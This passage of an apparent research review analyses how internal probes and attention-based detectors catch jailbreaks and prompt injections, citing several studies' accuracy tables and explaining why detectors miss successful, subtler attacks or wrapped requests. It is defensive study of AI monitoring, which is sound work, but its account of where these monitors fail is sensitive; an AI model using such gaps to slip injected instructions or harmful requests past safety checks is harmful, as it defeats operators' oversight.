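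*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether its probes rely on surface features of the prompt. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the AUROC by only 0.7 points, and in most comparisons the probes beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points. But in one check, a classifier using only prompt length reached an AUROC of 0.995. Prompt length may also have confounded Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy score.

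### Attack methods missing from the training data

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and collected 10,800 attempts. (That is 300 more than 35 × 300, and the extra ones are presumably the prompts without an attack.) An automatic judge decided whether each of five models had given harmful help. The main probes used the hidden state at the final prompt position, averaged over all $L$ layers:

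$$\bar h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_N^{\ell}$$

In each test on new attacks, the researchers left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data. The table compares the linear probes' average accuracy on these held-out attacks with their accuracy on familiar ones.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar attacks | Accuracy, held-out attacks | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
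| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 62% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 64% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 79% | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41% | over 60% |

The results are even weaker than they look. On Llama 3.2 3B, every attack method failed at least 86% of the time. If the test used all 300 attempts, as the reported sample sizes suggest, always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate for each method. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, which may have made the probes predict success too often. An AUROC would show whether the probes still ranked successful attempts above failed ones.

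Small neural networks did slightly better than linear probes on Gemma and Qwen, but worse on the other three models. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. They acknowledge that all attacks might share a feature their probes could not find. Averaging the layers also discards the differences between them, so a classifier with separate weights for each layer might still do better.

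The probes predicted success poorly on new attacks, but another experiment suggests that they had found features that affect the models' behaviour, not just wording that happens to accompany successful jailbreaks. The researchers used the probes to push the models' hidden states towards those of failed jailbreaks. Average compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8% when the probe was a small neural network, and to 15.2% when it was linear.

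An operator who wants to block every harmful request doesn't need to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, but detecting harm in new jailbreaks is still difficult. Fomin's Llama probe was 78.6% accurate on WildJailbreak when that dataset was held out of training. About 91% of the prompts were malicious, so flagging every prompt would have been more accurate. All of these tests use fixed attacks, so a probe that passes them may still fail against attackers who know about it and adapt.

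### A high score in the wrong place

The final-position probes in *Before the Last Token* missed some jailbreaks even though they responded to the harmful request inside the wrapper. The table covers the missed jailbreaks in which a program could locate the request. It compares the highest score within the request, averaged over these jailbreaks, with the average score at the final position. The threshold is 0.5.

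| Model | Jailbreaks missed | Request located | Score at the request | Score at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral 7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

Plain harmful requests from the same benchmark averaged 0.929 at the final position on Llama, so the low final scores aren't typical of harmful requests. The wrapper apparently changes the final hidden state so that this probe scores it low. The program could not locate the request in the other 163 missed jailbreaks on Llama, and the probe may have missed these for different reasons.

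The score of 0.998 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the highest-scoring token in harmless XSTest prompts also averaged 0.998 on Llama. The score at the final position of those prompts averaged only 0.229. The probe was trained only on final positions, so its scores elsewhere in a prompt may mean little.

There is better evidence about why the final position fails. The probe first reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers and ignores the rest. For any direction $d$ in the hidden state, the share that survives this step is

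$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Here $\Pi_W d$ is the part of $d$ that the 64 numbers can represent. On Llama, this part accounts for 9.0% of the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 3.5% of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For a random direction, the expected share is about 1.6%. The probe therefore discards nearly everything that distinguishes the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts at the final position.

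The proposed remedy is to score the whole sequence of hidden states with the pair of hidden Markov models described earlier. The score is an average over the prompt, so one unusual token has little influence. This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo.

The method's false positive rates on XSTest were 6% to 15%. XSTest is deliberately difficult, but these rates would be too high for a system that blocks users outright. Longer harmless prompts tended to get higher scores, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.48, so length may cause some of the false positives. *Before the Last Token* presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

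Another option is to train a probe on every token position. The ten-token probe that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini combines token scores during training on both harmless prompts and attacks, so it can learn to keep the scores of harmless passages low.

### Detecting an attack or its success

A detector that recognises attacks can still miss the ones that work. Gupta and Tembey studied this by comparing five internal methods on 2,000 prompt injections against each of two models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each injection placed an instruction inside material the model was supposed to summarise, translate or otherwise process. An attack counted as successful only if the model followed that instruction in its reply, which happened 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

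The table shows how well each method separated failed and successful attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts, as an AUROC.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen: failed / successful | Gemma: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | an injection, from the final position | 0.898 / 0.637 | 0.980 / 0.821 |
| Jacobian lens | words related to attacks | 0.850 / 0.753 | 0.788 / 0.519 |
| Exposure probe | a recent injection, from the final position | 0.812 / 0.873 | 0.615 / 0.855 |
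| Role Confusion | outside text that resembles system instructions | 0.631 / 0.822 | 0.757 / 0.802 |
| Attention Tracker | attention to the outside text | 0.691 / 0.949 | 0.636 / 0.887 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens did better on failed attacks, and the other three did better on successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces a strong sign of an attack but is easy for the model to reject. A subtler one may produce a weaker sign and influence the reply more.

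Attention Tracker measures that influence more directly. It uses a few attention heads that shifted towards the injected text in a small set of artificial attacks. For each head, it compares the attention that the final prompt position gives to the trusted task with the attention it gives to the outside text:

$$f = \frac{A_{\text{task}}}{A_{\text{task}} + A_{\text{outside}}} \qquad\qquad s = 1 - \bar f$$

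The score $s$ uses the average of $f$ over the chosen heads. If a head gives 0.06 of its attention to the task and 0.02 to the outside text, $f$ is 0.75 and the head's contribution is 0.25. If an attack reverses the two amounts, the contribution rises to 0.75.

PIShield and the exposure probe both use the final position, so position can't fully explain these differences. The two methods also use different layers, and PIShield was trained on clean and injected prompts, while the exposure probe was trained on sessions in which an AI agent used tools.

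The classifier on the Jacobian lens's output also used the first 20 reply tokens, so its result doesn't measure detection before the reply. Even with these tokens, it was barely better than guessing on successful attacks on Gemma. The tokens may have raised its scores on failed attacks, since a model that rejects an injection often mentions it.

Some of the differences may come from the wording of the attacks. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that contained an extra passage telling the model to obey the hidden instruction. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. Each method worked better on the same kind of attack for both models, so the extra passage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The researchers also had to adapt the methods to a common prompt format, which may have made some work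 less well than in their original settings.

Attention Tracker's advantage may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the user makes the harmful request and there is often no separate outside text. In Luo and colleagues' tests, classifiers based on attention gave successful jailbreaks lower scores than failed ones until the researchers retrained the classifiers with labels showing which jailbreaks had succeeded.

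Success labels seem to help with prompt injection as well. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues that Gupta and Tembey cite, a detector of injections separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained on success labels. But Kirch and colleagues' probes, also trained on success labels, did poorly on new attack methods, so an operator using this approach would need to test it on attacks missing from the training data.
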